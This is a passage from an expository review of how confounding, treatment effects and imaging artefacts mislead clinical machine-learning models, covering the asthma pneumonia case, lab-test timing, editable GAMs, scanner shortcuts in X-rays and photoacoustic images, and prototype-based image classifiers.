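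The researchers reasoned that the neural networks had surely also learned that asthma lowers risk. They knew of several repairs, such as retraining the networks without asthmatic patients, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what other patterns might need repair. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive aggressive treatment, and a network might then recommend sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but anyone could change that weight to zero or to a positive number.

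Researchers comparing models before a clinical trial caught the problem, not clinicians treating a patient. They knew enough medicine to see that the rule was odd, and enough about hospital routine to explain why it held. They also had some luck in noticing it, because the care was effective enough to reverse the sign of the association.

Whether the weight for asthma looks wrong depends on how much intensive care lowers the risk. Suppose, hypothetically, that 11% of other pneumonia patients die and that 20% of asthmatic patients would die on an ordinary ward. If intensive care cuts the asthmatic patients' risk to 6%, a logistic regression with asthma as its only input gives it a weight of −0.66, which looks wrong because it implies that asthma lowers the risk. If intensive care cuts the risk only to 13%, the weight is 0.19, which looks plausible. The weight would be 0.70 if asthmatic patients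 were treated on an ordinary ward. The second model therefore also badly understates their risk without intensive care, but its readers would have no reason to object.

### Treatment on the path to the outcome

Epidemiologists would call intensive care a mediator here, rather than a confounder in the strict sense, because a history of asthma leads doctors to choose intensive care, which then lowers the risk of death. The negative weight correctly describes how asthmatic patients fared under the care they received, but it becomes dangerous when a hospital uses it to decide whether they should receive that care.

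As with the X-ray machine, recording intensive care would help the developers only if some patients broke the pattern, which here means asthmatic patients who did not receive it. According to *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025), the pneumonia records come from 78 American hospitals and cover only inpatients. They therefore leave out patients whom doctors sent home instead of admitting, although the model was meant to help decide whom to send home. Caruana and colleagues point out that changing or randomising patients' care to collect better data would usually be unethical.

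### Other odd terms in the same records

For their 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues trained a new model on one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, 11% of whom died. The model was a GAM with 46 inputs and ten added terms for pairs of inputs. A reader can view each of these pair terms as a coloured grid. The model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, a black box that averages many decision trees.

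Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. In Lengerich and colleagues' later model of the pneumonia data, the odds of death are more than 30% lower with a history of chest pain, 20% lower with asthma and 18% lower with chronic lung disease. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, received earlier and more aggressive care. They had not confirmed this, but said they would remove or redraw the terms if further investigation did.

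Nobody noticed the chest-pain pattern for about twenty years. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract, explains that the rule learner of the 1990s had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease, though the neural network had probably learned both patterns. Nobody recognised the problem in the original project's logistic regression either, although that model was readable.

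Some of the curves reflected how staff filled in the records. Blood urea nitrogen, or BUN, is a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. Most patients had a BUN of 0, because the database used 0 when the test had not been done or staff assumed the result was normal. The model predicted a lower risk for these patients, which suggests that doctors tend not to order the test for people who look healthy. Heart rate was recorded as 0 for 91% of patients, and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. This was discovered only because the curve had a strange shape.

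Risk also jumped slightly at age 67 and again at 86, then fell after 100, for reasons that remained unexplained. The first jump might reflect retirement and a change of insurance, and the second might mean that doctors treat people over 85 differently. Either jump could also be due to chance in the sample or to another variable. Caruana and colleagues stress that their models are built on correlations, and that they let people raise questions that further analysis has to answer.

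Suspicious terms are harder to find in a larger model. The same paper describes a second GAM, which predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. It has 3,956 inputs and more than 4,000 terms. For each of three patients, the authors showed only the six terms that added most to the predicted risk. A term that misleadingly lowers the risk, as asthma did, would not appear in such a list. They did notice one such pattern, a lower risk for people with 100 to 200 outpatient visits in the past year. Many of these people were dialysis patients, who visit the hospital once or twice a week and get their regular care there.

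### Laboratory tests and the decision to order them

The BUN curve suggests that a doctor's decision to order a test is itself informative. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how informative it is, using the records of all 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals over one year. They studied 272 kinds of laboratory test, and the outcome was whether the hospitals' records showed the patient as alive three years later.

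For 233 of the 272 tests, simply having the test was associated with survival, after adjustment for age, sex and race. For 211 of these, patients who had the test were more likely to die. Patients who had any of the other 22, which included cholesterol tests, were more likely to survive, because doctors order these tests at routine check-ups.

The timing of a test was also associated with survival. A white blood cell count outside the normal range can indicate conditions such as infection or leukaemia. Yet 85.4% of patients with a normal count at 4 am survived, compared with 93.0% of those with a low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with a high count at 4 pm. Doctors seldom order blood tests in the middle of the night unless they think the patient is ill. Similarly, 78.9% of patients with a normal count less than a day after their previous test survived, compared with 97.4% of those with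 a low count at least a year after theirs.

For each kind of test, Agniel and colleagues then fitted one GAM to the results and another to the timing (the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the previous test). For 174 tests, at least one of the two models improved on predictions of survival from age, sex and race, and for 118 of these (68%), the timing predicted survival better than the result. This margin depends on having two tests per patient, because the interval between them was the most useful part of the timing. When the researchers used only one test per patient, the numerical result was the best single predictor for 106 of 248 tests and the hour of the day for 104.

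These models were deliberately simple, and the data were more than a decade old at publication. Some blood values also vary naturally over the day, so the effect of the hour may be partly biological. But the study shows that a laboratory value in a risk model could easily stand in for a doctor's worry, much as haze stood in for the portable machine. Even then, the curve for white cells would look medically sensible. Agniel and colleagues found the effect because they looked for it and had the time of every order. A model that takes only test results as inputs does not show those times.

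Even choosing patients with enough data can introduce the problem. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, examined 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic services. On the scale anaesthetists use to rate ill health, patients in class four had about five times as many days with laboratory results as patients in class one, the healthiest. A researcher who keeps only patients with plenty of results will therefore have a sicker group than the hospital's patients as a whole.

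### Jumps at treatment thresholds

Doctors often start a treatment when a measurement reaches a round number, which can make the observed risk drop at that number. In an invented example, the risk of death without treatment rises evenly from 10% at a blood test level of 40 to 30% at a level of 60. Doctors treat everyone at 50 or above, and the treatment halves the risk. The observed risk then rises to 19% at 49, drops to 10% at 50 and rises again to 15% at 60. A model trained on these patients rates someone at 55 as safer than someone at 45. If the hospital used the model to decide whom to treat, it could withhold treatment from the patient at 55 and raise that patient's risk from 12.5% to 25%.

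Lengerich and colleagues searched for such patterns in the pneumonia records and in three versions of MIMIC, whose intensive-care records span three decades at one Boston hospital. They fitted GAMs and ran two automatic checks on each curve. For a jump, the test value is

log-likelihood of the outcomes with the jump − log-likelihood with a straight line across it

so a large positive value means that the jump fits the patients' outcomes much better than a gradual change would. The second check looks for humps, where the risk rises and then falls. It ignores valleys, because a valley usually marks the healthy range of a measurement.

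The risk curve for serum sodium had a hump in all three versions of MIMIC. Risk rose as expected when sodium went above the healthy range of 135 to 145 mEq/L, but it began to fall at 150, and patients above 155 had a lower risk than patients at 145. Creatinine, which builds up when the kidneys fail, had a similar curve in the newest version, with the highest risk at 3 to 5 mg/dL and a lower risk above that.

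The newest version also records treatments. Patients received more water and electrolyte replacement around the sodium level where risk fell, and continuous dialysis use rose sharply at creatinine levels of 3 and 6. This association supports the explanation that treatment caused the humps, although it doesn't prove it. Lengerich and colleagues say that only prospective studies could determine the cause, and that some jumps may occur because too few patients had values in that range.

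The curves also changed between versions of MIMIC. In the oldest version, risk rose steeply between BUN levels of 20 and 35. It rose less steeply in later versions, probably because treatment had improved. Jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 also faded, though one at 80 remained. A model trained on old records can therefore reflect treatment practices that the hospital has since abandoned.

In this approach, the signs of treatment appear only when doctors treat at the wrong point. Suppose the treatment in the invented example brings everyone's risk to 20%, whatever their level, and doctors start it at 50, where the untreated risk is also 20%. The curve would rise to 20% and stay there, with no jump or hump. Because this is medically believable, a reader would miss the effect of treatment, even though a patient at 60 would have a risk of 30% without it.

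### Different algorithms, different curves

Clinicians can notice a jump in a risk curve only if the fitted model shows it. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared several ways of fitting a GAM on ten datasets, six of them medical. Four algorithms had average AUCs within 0.2 percentage points of each other, yet their curves could look quite different. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) builds each curve from many small decision trees, so the curve can contain sharp steps. Spline methods produce smooth curves. FLAM penalises changes from one value to the next and tends to produce flat stretches.

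One of their examples is a measure of how well patients' lungs pass oxygen into the blood, taken from the oldest version of MIMIC. Staff usually don't measure it in healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data had filled the gaps with the average value, 332. EBM and FLAM both showed a sudden drop in risk at 332, caused by the filled-in values. The spline could not bend that sharply, so it spread the drop over values from 300 to 600 and underestimated risk for patients in that range. A doctor who saw only the spline's smooth curve would have had no reason to ask about missing data.

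For systolic blood pressure, the tree-based method EBM showed dips in risk near 175, 200 and 225, which Chang and colleagues attribute to treatment thresholds. The other two methods did not show them. But tree-based methods can also show jumps that don't exist. In another of the paper's experiments, the researchers kept the patients' real measurements but replaced the real outcomes with ones generated from a smooth spline model. The tree-based methods still showed an abrupt jump at 225 and a drop at 175.

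That raises doubts about the work on thresholds, since Lengerich and colleagues also use EBMs. They refitted their models on 100 resampled sets of patients to see which details were stable. This guards against chance, but not against a tendency that all tree-based models share. The treatment records are better evidence, because they don't depend on how the algorithm fits curves. The asthma pattern is also better supported, since a yes-or-no input has no curve to distort, and rule learning, logistic regression and GAMs all found the pattern.

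The training algorithm can even determine whether a suspect input seems to matter. Chang and colleagues trained two versions of EBM on records of criminal defendants in Florida. The standard version considers every input in turn, while the other always picks the input that reduces the error most. Their AUCs were almost equal, at 74.3% and 74.5%. However, the standard version showed a clear effect of race and the other showed hardly any. They warn that in the second version, inputs correlated with race may have absorbed its effect, as haze absorbed the effect of the machine.

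Chang and colleagues still recommend tree-based GAMs overall, partly because these models reveal anomalies in the data. A hospital could reasonably fit more than one kind of GAM and investigate wherever the curves disagree, though this would not expose a pattern that looks believable and is the same under every algorithm.

### Editing the curves

Once someone has found a misleading curve, they can redraw it. *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) introduced a program that lets doctors do this on screen without writing code. The user selects part of a curve and can flatten it, draw a straight line across it, force it to rise steadily or remove its effect. Other panels show how the edit changes the model's performance and which patients it affects, and a saved history lets users undo their changes.

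A later paper, *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022), describes how two physicians on the research team used it. One had trained a GAM on 26,564 children to predict treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its temperature curve peaked at about 96°F (35.6°C), which has no physiological explanation, so the team smoothed out the peak. The curve also dipped between 103 and 104°F, perhaps because doctors wait to see whether medicine lowers a fever before treating for sepsis. The team flattened this dip in case it made feverish children look healthier than they were.

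Risk was level over a range of moderately fast breathing rates. The physician kept this plateau, which a straight line would have removed, because children with asthma or bronchiolitis often breathe that fast and seldom need treatment for sepsis.

The physician preferred false alarms to missed cases of sepsis, so some edits aimed at safety rather than accuracy. Predicted risk fell for children with very low blood pressure, and the physician raised it, although many of those readings were probably errors. Predicted risk also rose suddenly at extremely high readings, which were most likely errors too, but the team left that rise in place because it erred on the safe side. A deeper problem is that the model predicted whether a child received treatment for sepsis, not whether the child had it. Editing an input's curve cannot correct the doctors' decisions that the model learned to predict.

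The team also edited the pneumonia model, raising the risk for patients over 100 to match that of slightly younger ones and smoothing the jump at 86. They set the effect of asthma to zero, which gives asthmatic patients an average risk. Wang and colleagues call this step conservative, since the true risk may well be above average, and say that further experiments are needed. Setting the asthma curve to zero leaves the other curves unchanged, whereas retraining without asthma could move its effect to related inputs such as wheezing. But the other curves were fitted alongside asthma and may already reflect some of the care that asthmatic patients received.

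There is little evidence that such edits help new patients. The team observed the effects of its edits on 5,000 patients drawn from the training data. The change for people over 100 lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004 and caused two false alarms among the 28 patients it affected. Wang and colleagues note that small edits barely change overall figures, and that their safeguards can't guarantee that users won't introduce harmful bias. They had not yet adapted the edited sepsis model for use in a large hospital, though they planned to.

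Seven data scientists also tried the program on a model of loan repayment. All seven gave it the top rating for enjoyment, which does not show that their edits were right. They disagreed about whether to change a curve that most of them found believable, and one of them warned that anybody could add any relationship they liked. Another, who works in finance, said that removing small bumps from models had improved their accuracy in use. That claim does concern new cases, but it is an anecdote from outside medicine.

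An ordinary test on held-out patients could not settle the question for asthma. In the invented example, removing the effect of asthma raises the predicted risk of death for asthmatic patients from 6% to about 11%, although 6% of them die under their usual care. The edited model therefore predicts worse at any hospital that sends them to intensive care. In *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) considers the original pneumonia model right for health insurers, who need to predict outcomes under existing care, but not for treatment decisions. Treatment decisions depend on the risk on an ordinary ward, which is 20% in the example, well above even the edited model's prediction. To find the real figure, researchers would need records from hospitals where asthmatic patients with pneumonia received ordinary care.

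## Acquisition artefacts found in medical image collections

Researchers could find the asthma pattern because the pneumonia records listed asthma as a separate variable. In an X-ray, traces of a hospital's equipment and routines are mixed with the anatomy in the pixels the model receives, so someone has to search for them.

Nearly all research on these artefacts has used black-box networks. The findings still matter for interpretable models, because the artefacts and their link with the diagnosis are in the images, and any model trained on those images can use them, even one with a readable last step. A point score that a radiologist fills in by hand is safer, since an artefact can affect it only by changing what the radiologist writes down. The size of the effect applies less reliably to other models, because it depends on how developers build and train each network.

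### Recognising the hospital

The word "portable" that Rudin mentions comes from an early audit of chest X-rays, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gathered 158,323 films from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They used films from the first two sources to train networks to detect pneumonia and kept the Indiana films for external validation.

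At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of films were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% at Indiana. Most of Mount Sinai's films were portable scans of inpatients, while all of Indiana's came from outpatients. Mount Sinai's films were also labelled by a looser standard than the other two sources used. A program processed the radiology reports and marked a film as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

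Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the pneumonia films in the two training collections but only 20% of the other films. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film, without looking at the images, gives an AUC of 0.861 for detecting pneumonia.

A network trained on both collections had an AUC of 0.931 on new films from the two hospitals combined, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's films alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. The combined AUC can be higher than either hospital's because many of the film pairs used to calculate it match a pneumonia film from Mount Sinai with a pneumonia-free film from the NIH. The network can rank such a pair correctly just by recognising the hospitals. Networks trained at a single hospital had already reached 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.750 at the NIH, so adding the other hospital's films hardly helped at either hospital.

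The combined network's AUC fell from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana, so anyone who had relied on the first figure would have expected too much of the network. Yet the two single-hospital networks did worse there, at 0.756 and 0.725, so the combined network may have learned more about both pneumonia and hospitals, though Indiana had too few pneumonia films (39) to be sure.

To isolate the effect of the hospital, Zech and colleagues drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the pneumonia rate at 5% in every group but varied how the cases were split between the hospitals. In the table, the AUC for predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone can be calculated from each hospital's pneumonia rate.

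| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC of the hospital alone | Network's AUC, same two hospitals | Network's AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on new films from the same hospitals, but it did no better on films from Indiana. The Indiana figures are lower for the unbalanced groups than for the balanced one, though the exact size of the drop is uncertain because there were so few cases.

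Another network learned to identify the hospital each X-ray came from, and was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH films and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai films. It used the metal tokens that technicians place beside patients to mark left and right. Cropping out the tokens would not have hidden the hospital, because when the researchers divided NIH films into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per film were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

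Training at a single hospital doesn't avoid the problem either. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable films taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test films. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers. The archive stored the emergency department's films with inverted colours, so that air looked white, and with distinctive lettering, including a note that the scanner was portable.

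These differences are easy to see when the films are side by side, but Zech and colleagues noticed them only when they later reviewed the images by hand.

### Hip fractures and the circumstances of the scan

A network that can recognise which scanner took an image doesn't necessarily use that information to diagnose disease. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) tested how much a fracture detector depended on such information. They collected 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients, and about 3% of the X-rays showed a fracture. They also had five facts about each patient, such as age and whether the patient had recently fallen, and 14 about the patient's care, such as the scanner, the technician and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority.

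The researchers passed each film through a network pre-trained on everyday pictures, which turned it into 2,048 numbers. They then fitted logistic regressions to those numbers. The scanner accounted for more of the variation in the numbers than anything else they examined, although the network had not been trained on X-rays. The regressions predicted all 19 facts better than chance, with an AUC of 1.00 for the scanner model and 0.79 for priority orders, slightly better than the 0.78 for fractures.

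The last step here was a logistic regression, the simplest of the readable models, but information about the scanner had already reached it through the network. Replacing the regression with a few prototypes or named concepts would make that step easier to follow, but they could still carry the same information.

Badgeley and colleagues then matched patients to test what the fracture detector relied on. They kept all 207 fracture films in the test set and changed only the fracture-free films used for comparison. When they chose those films at random, the AUC was 0.77. It was 0.76 when the two groups had similar ages and proportions of women, and 0.67 when they were similar on all five patient characteristics. When the researchers also matched the groups on care, including the scanner, the AUC fell to 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58), so the detector may have been no better than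 chance.

Matching does not change the fractures themselves, so a detector that recognised broken bone should have kept most of its performance. When Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test with a different hip-fracture network, which Gale and colleagues had built from other data, its AUC stayed at 0.99. They had fewer variables to match on, so this test was less strict, but the result suggests that a network can learn to recognise the fracture even though its films also carry information about the hospital.

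The study also suggests how a hidden shortcut could mislead a careful doctor. Suppose a network doubles its odds of a fracture because it recognises the emergency department's scanner. A doctor who knows that emergency patients have more fractures might double the odds again, counting the same fact twice and quadrupling the original odds.

Badgeley and colleagues simulated such a doctor with a formula that treats the network's prediction and five facts about the patient as independent evidence. This gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together and 0.79 for the patient facts alone, so the network was still useful to the simulated doctor. But the formula counts any evidence the two sources share twice, which probably harms the estimated risk more than the AUC.

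### Artefacts that a clinician can see

Some artefacts are obvious to anyone who looks at the image. They include rulers, ink, lettering, tubes, colour patches in skin photographs and casts in ankle X-rays.

Surgical ink can appear in a photograph because a doctor has marked a mole for removal. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes an earlier test of a network that distinguished melanomas from benign moles. Skin markings beside several benign moles made the network rate them as more suspicious, which significantly lowered its specificity, the share of benign moles it correctly cleared. The paper's own collection also included photographs with ink. All its photographs were of melanomas, so the ink could not make a benign mole look malignant, but the paper acknowledges a theoretical risk that doctors had outlined the thicker, more suspicious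 melanomas.

Chest drains are a better-measured case. They treat pneumothorax, so films that show one often come from patients who have already been diagnosed. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites the standard result from Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2020). A network trained on the NIH films had an AUC for pneumothorax of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on those without. The lower figure matters more to a doctor in an emergency department, where patients arrive before anyone has inserted a drain. Zech and colleagues warned that a network trained on such films might miss a pneumothorax in these patients.

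Pedersen and colleagues looked for the same weakness in MedCLIP, a newer model trained on medical images and text. They left its image network unchanged and attached 17 linear classifiers, called probes, at different depths. The final probe had an AUC of 0.840 for pneumothorax among NIH films with drains and 0.812 among those without.

That gap is much smaller than Oakden-Rayner's, but it doesn't show that MedCLIP makes no use of drains. Pedersen and colleagues also split the pneumothorax-free films by whether they showed a drain, so every film in the first group was labelled as having one. Detecting drains can't help a model rank films that all contain them. A model that only detected drains would have an AUC of 0.5 in both groups, and so no gap between them.

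The drain labels are only loosely associated with pneumothorax. Drains are labelled in 63% of the test films with a pneumothorax and 46% of those without, so the drain label alone has an AUC of about 0.59 for detecting pneumothorax. People labelled the drains in the pneumothorax films, but a network labelled the rest. Pedersen and colleagues examined five images by eye and found drains in three that the network had labelled as having none. Five images are too few to estimate an error rate, but these errors cast doubt on comparisons that depend on the labels.

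The other probes measured how MedCLIP's confidence changed from layer to layer. Confidence in the pneumothorax films rose sharply in the late layers, as it had in earlier experiments by Boland and colleagues with artificial coloured squares. Pedersen and colleagues took this as a sign of a localised shortcut, such as a drain. However, confidence also rose for pneumothorax films without drains, so MedCLIP may have been detecting the disease itself at that depth.

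### Signals that pass for disease

An artefact is harder to catch when it resembles something a doctor would expect to see, as artefacts of exposure and positioning can. A radiologist can see that a film is pale or that the patient was lying down, but may attribute the paleness to the lungs and the posture to how ill the patient is.

A shortcut based on an acquisition artefact can survive external validation. Zech and colleagues suggest that a pneumonia network might learn to assign a higher risk to X-rays from portable scanners. Since many hospitals use these scanners for their sickest patients, the network could predict well elsewhere too. But it would be of little use to the doctor who ordered the portable scan, who already knows that the patient is very ill.

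Many aspects of how microscope slides are prepared and scanned can also confound a model. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, lists staining, scanner optics, magnification, chemical fixing and slice thickness among the reasons models perform differently from one laboratory to another. A heavy stain, for instance, makes cell nuclei look darker, and dark nuclei can also be a sign of cancer. If a model's explanation highlights a dark patch, a pathologist would have no reason to suspect the stain.

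The misleading signal can also be a real feature of the tumour. Muhammad Dawood, Fayyaz Minhas and colleagues studied networks that predict a tumour's molecular properties from microscope images, to guide treatment without a separate laboratory test. They analysed more than 8,000 patient samples of breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancer, according to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, an account of their 2026 paper in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*.

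One of the properties was a mutation in the BRAF gene. It often occurs with microsatellite instability, a build-up of unrepaired DNA errors. A network can therefore learn to recognise the instability and predict the mutation from it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of 1,000 tumours have the instability, and that the mutation is present in 40% of those 200 but only 5% of the other 800. A network that detects the instability perfectly, and nothing else, predicts the mutation with an AUC of 0.77 across all the tumours, but its AUC within each group is 0.5.

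Dawood and colleagues tested real networks within subgroups, such as only high-grade breast cancers or only tumours with the instability, and accuracy fell substantially. For some tasks the networks scored just over 80%, compared with about 75% for a prediction from tumour grade alone, which pathologists already record.

Standardising stains and scanners would not remove the problem, because the tumour properties in this study are not acquisition artefacts. Inspecting the model might not reveal it either. If a part-prototype model identified the BRAF mutation by comparing tissue patches that show the instability, a pathologist would see real tumour in every patch and a plausible resemblance between them.

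### Traces that nobody can see

Zech and colleagues suspected that their networks also recognised hospitals by subtle differences in image processing and compression, but they could not show which differences mattered. A more recent study of photoacoustic imaging traced several of the artefacts that its scanners left in the images to particular parts of the machine.

Photoacoustic scanners send laser pulses into tissue and use the resulting sound waves to map properties such as how much oxygen the blood carries. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) compared four scanners of the same model. One had broken sensors that left streaks in its images. In another, every eighth sensor responded slightly too early. The scanners also differed in background noise and laser energy.

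The researchers had images of 295 people from two of the machines, taken in studies of peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs. They corrected the early sensors, filled in for the broken ones, reduced the noise and aligned the depth of the skin. This largely removed the visible streaks and rings. A statistical measure of how strongly the images depended on the machine fell from 0.440 to 0.189, but the corresponding figure for the disease was only 0.043.

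A network trained on the corrected images still identified the machine with an AUC of 1.0. When the researchers cropped the images to 3 by 3 mm patches, about 1% of the original area, the AUC was 0.98 with all the laser wavelengths and 0.74 with only one.

A clinician who looked at one of those patches would see a few millimetres of leg. A part-prototype model could display the patch and its similarity score without revealing that the machine had influenced the score. Information about the patient can cause the same problem. *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* (Knopp, Bender and colleagues, 2025) reports that networks for photoacoustic images can use a patient's sex as a shortcut.

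Bender and colleagues found that heat maps changed when a network relied on the machine. The highlighted areas moved from the central tissue towards the region above the skin and, in the most extreme case, an arc of noise. They showed this by averaging the maps over many people and comparing them with maps from a network trained without the shortcut, but a clinician looking at a single patient's heat map has no such comparison.

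### When a trace becomes a shortcut

A trace that a network can detect does no harm if it is unrelated to the diagnosis. Bender and colleagues describe these two properties with terms from earlier research. A signal's detectability is how easily a network can find it in the image, and its utility is how much it helps to predict the label. A signal that has both can become a shortcut.

Pedersen and colleagues' figures for PadChest, a Spanish collection of chest X-rays, illustrate the difference clearly. The films came from Philips and Imaging Dynamics machines, and the same 21,770 test films were used for two diagnoses. The first three columns below are calculated from the film counts, and the last three give MedCLIP's results.

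| Diagnosis | Philips share, patients with it | Philips share, patients without it | AUC of the machine alone | MedCLIP, all films | MedCLIP, Philips | MedCLIP, Imaging Dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 95% | 49% | 0.73 | 0.875 | 0.801 | 0.852 |
| Enlarged heart | 51% | 49% | 0.51 | 0.905 | 0.893 | 0.917 |

Any traces the machines leave are in the films for both diagnoses, but they seem to help predict only pneumothorax. For an enlarged heart, MedCLIP's overall AUC lies between its AUCs for the two machines. For pneumothorax it is higher than either, as it was for Zech's combined network, which suggests that recognising the machine helped. This justifies further investigation but is not proof, because only 82 of the test films showed a pneumothorax and just four of those came from Imaging Dynamics. Imaging Dynamics films also have a visible "R" in the corner, which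 may be enough for a model to tell the machines apart.

Bender and colleagues could vary the utility directly. They selected training patients so that the disease was more or less strongly linked to one machine, and measured the link with the phi coefficient, φ. If half the patients are ill and each machine scans half of them, then

φ = share of patients who are ill on one machine − share who are ill on the other

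At φ = 0, knowing which machine took an image does not help predict the disease. At φ = 0.5, three-quarters of one machine's patients have the disease and a quarter of the other's do, so the machine alone predicts the disease with an AUC of 0.75. The researchers' networks could detect the disease itself with an AUC of only about 0.77. The networks could therefore use either a faint sign of disease or an unmistakable sign of the machine that was almost as useful.

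Networks trained with no link between machine and disease (φ = 0) performed about equally well on both machines, even when the link changed in the test images. Networks trained with a link of 0.5 did well only when the link in the test images was at least as strong and in the same direction. They tended to classify patients imaged on one machine as ill and patients imaged on the other as healthy. Bender and colleagues already saw this bias at 0.25, a split of 62.5% and 37.5%. A two-hospital study could easily reach that split by recruiting patients from different clinics.

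Information about the scanner was still detectable in the networks trained at φ = 0, mainly in their earlier layers. Finding this information in a model therefore can't establish that the diagnosis depends on it. Badgeley and colleagues came closer by using matching to make the scanner uninformative about the diagnosis, then measuring how well the model still performed.

When the machine and the disease coincided completely (φ = 1), Bender's networks based their decisions entirely on the machine. Bender and colleagues treat this as an extreme rather than a typical clinical situation, but some COVID-19 research came close. Early in the pandemic, developers often took COVID-19 films from one collection and other films from another, so any feature that distinguished the collections also distinguished patients with COVID-19 from those without it.

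Health Exec's *Mute AI not to be trusted to help make imaging-based diagnoses* reports that in 2021, Su-In Lee and colleagues at the University of Washington trained networks on image collections like those used in published COVID-19 studies. The networks performed far better on X-rays from the hospitals that supplied their training data than on X-rays from elsewhere, and they relied on shortcuts in both cases. Lee and colleagues warned that external validation alone may not reveal a flawed model.

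## Interpretable image models applied to real patient images

The networks in those audits did not show users which image features they relied on, so researchers had to find the artefacts in other ways. A part-prototype model displays the image patches it has learned to match, and a user might notice a drain or a ruler among them. Several groups have trained such models on ordinary patient images with no deliberately added artefacts.

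### How PIP-Net scores an image

*Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net* (Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues, 2023), the broadest of these studies, trained a part-prototype model called PIP-Net on four image collections. PIP-Net lays a 13 by 13 grid over the image, and a deep network gives each cell 768 numbers, one for each possible prototype. A high number means the cell closely matches that prototype.

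Training has two stages. In the first, the network receives no diagnoses. It learns to describe a patch in the same way when the image has been altered, so things that recur in the images, such as a screw, the edge of a bone or a printed letter, tend to get prototypes of their own. In the second stage, the network receives the diagnoses, adjusts the prototypes and learns how much each should count towards each diagnosis. Most of these weights end up at zero, and none is negative. The model then works as follows:

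presence of a prototype = its highest value in any cell of the grid

score for a diagnosis = sum of (presence × weight) over all prototypes

An older design, ProtoPNet, also counts evidence against a diagnosis. *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) gives ProtoPNet's weights as 1 for a prototype's own class and −0.5 for every other class. PIP-Net only adds evidence in favour, so if an image contains none of the relevant prototypes, every score is zero and the model abstains.

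Suppose, with invented numbers, that a photograph of a melanoma shows a ragged edge (presence 0.9, weight 4 towards "malignant") and a coloured sticker (presence 1, weight 5 towards "benign"). Multiplying presence by weight gives 3.6 for malignant and 5 for benign, so the model classifies the melanoma as benign. A reader who notices the sticker can set its weight to zero, which lowers the benign score to 0 and changes the classification to malignant without retraining.

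### What the prototypes revealed

Two of the four collections were public, one of skin lesions (ISIC) and one of bone X-rays from the shoulder to the fingers (MURA). The other two were hip and ankle X-rays from a Dutch hospital.

| Collection | Accuracy | Correct when disease is absent | Correct when disease is present | Prototypes in the model | Prototypes found per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
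| Skin lesions | 94.1% | 97.7% | 67.0% | 119 | 13.8 |
| Bones | 82.1% | 91.3% | 72.0% | 75 | 7.6 |
| Hips | 94.0% | 93.2% | 94.9% | 99 | 7.4 |
| Ankles | 77.3% | 77.8% | 76.9% | 29 | 2.5 |

Nauta and colleagues use "sensitivity" for the third column, although the word normally means the share of diseased patients a test detects. Their sensitivity of 97.7% for skin lesions is the share of benign lesions that the model classified correctly. The model missed a third of the malignant ones. Its accuracy of 94.1% is also less impressive than it looks, because a model that called every lesion benign would be 88% accurate.

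The more prototypes a model has, the more a person must inspect. The paper illustrates each prototype with ten example patches, so showing all 119 prototypes in the skin model this way would take 1,190 patches. A doctor assessing one patient needs to check only the prototypes found in that patient's image, about 14 for skin and two or three for an ankle.

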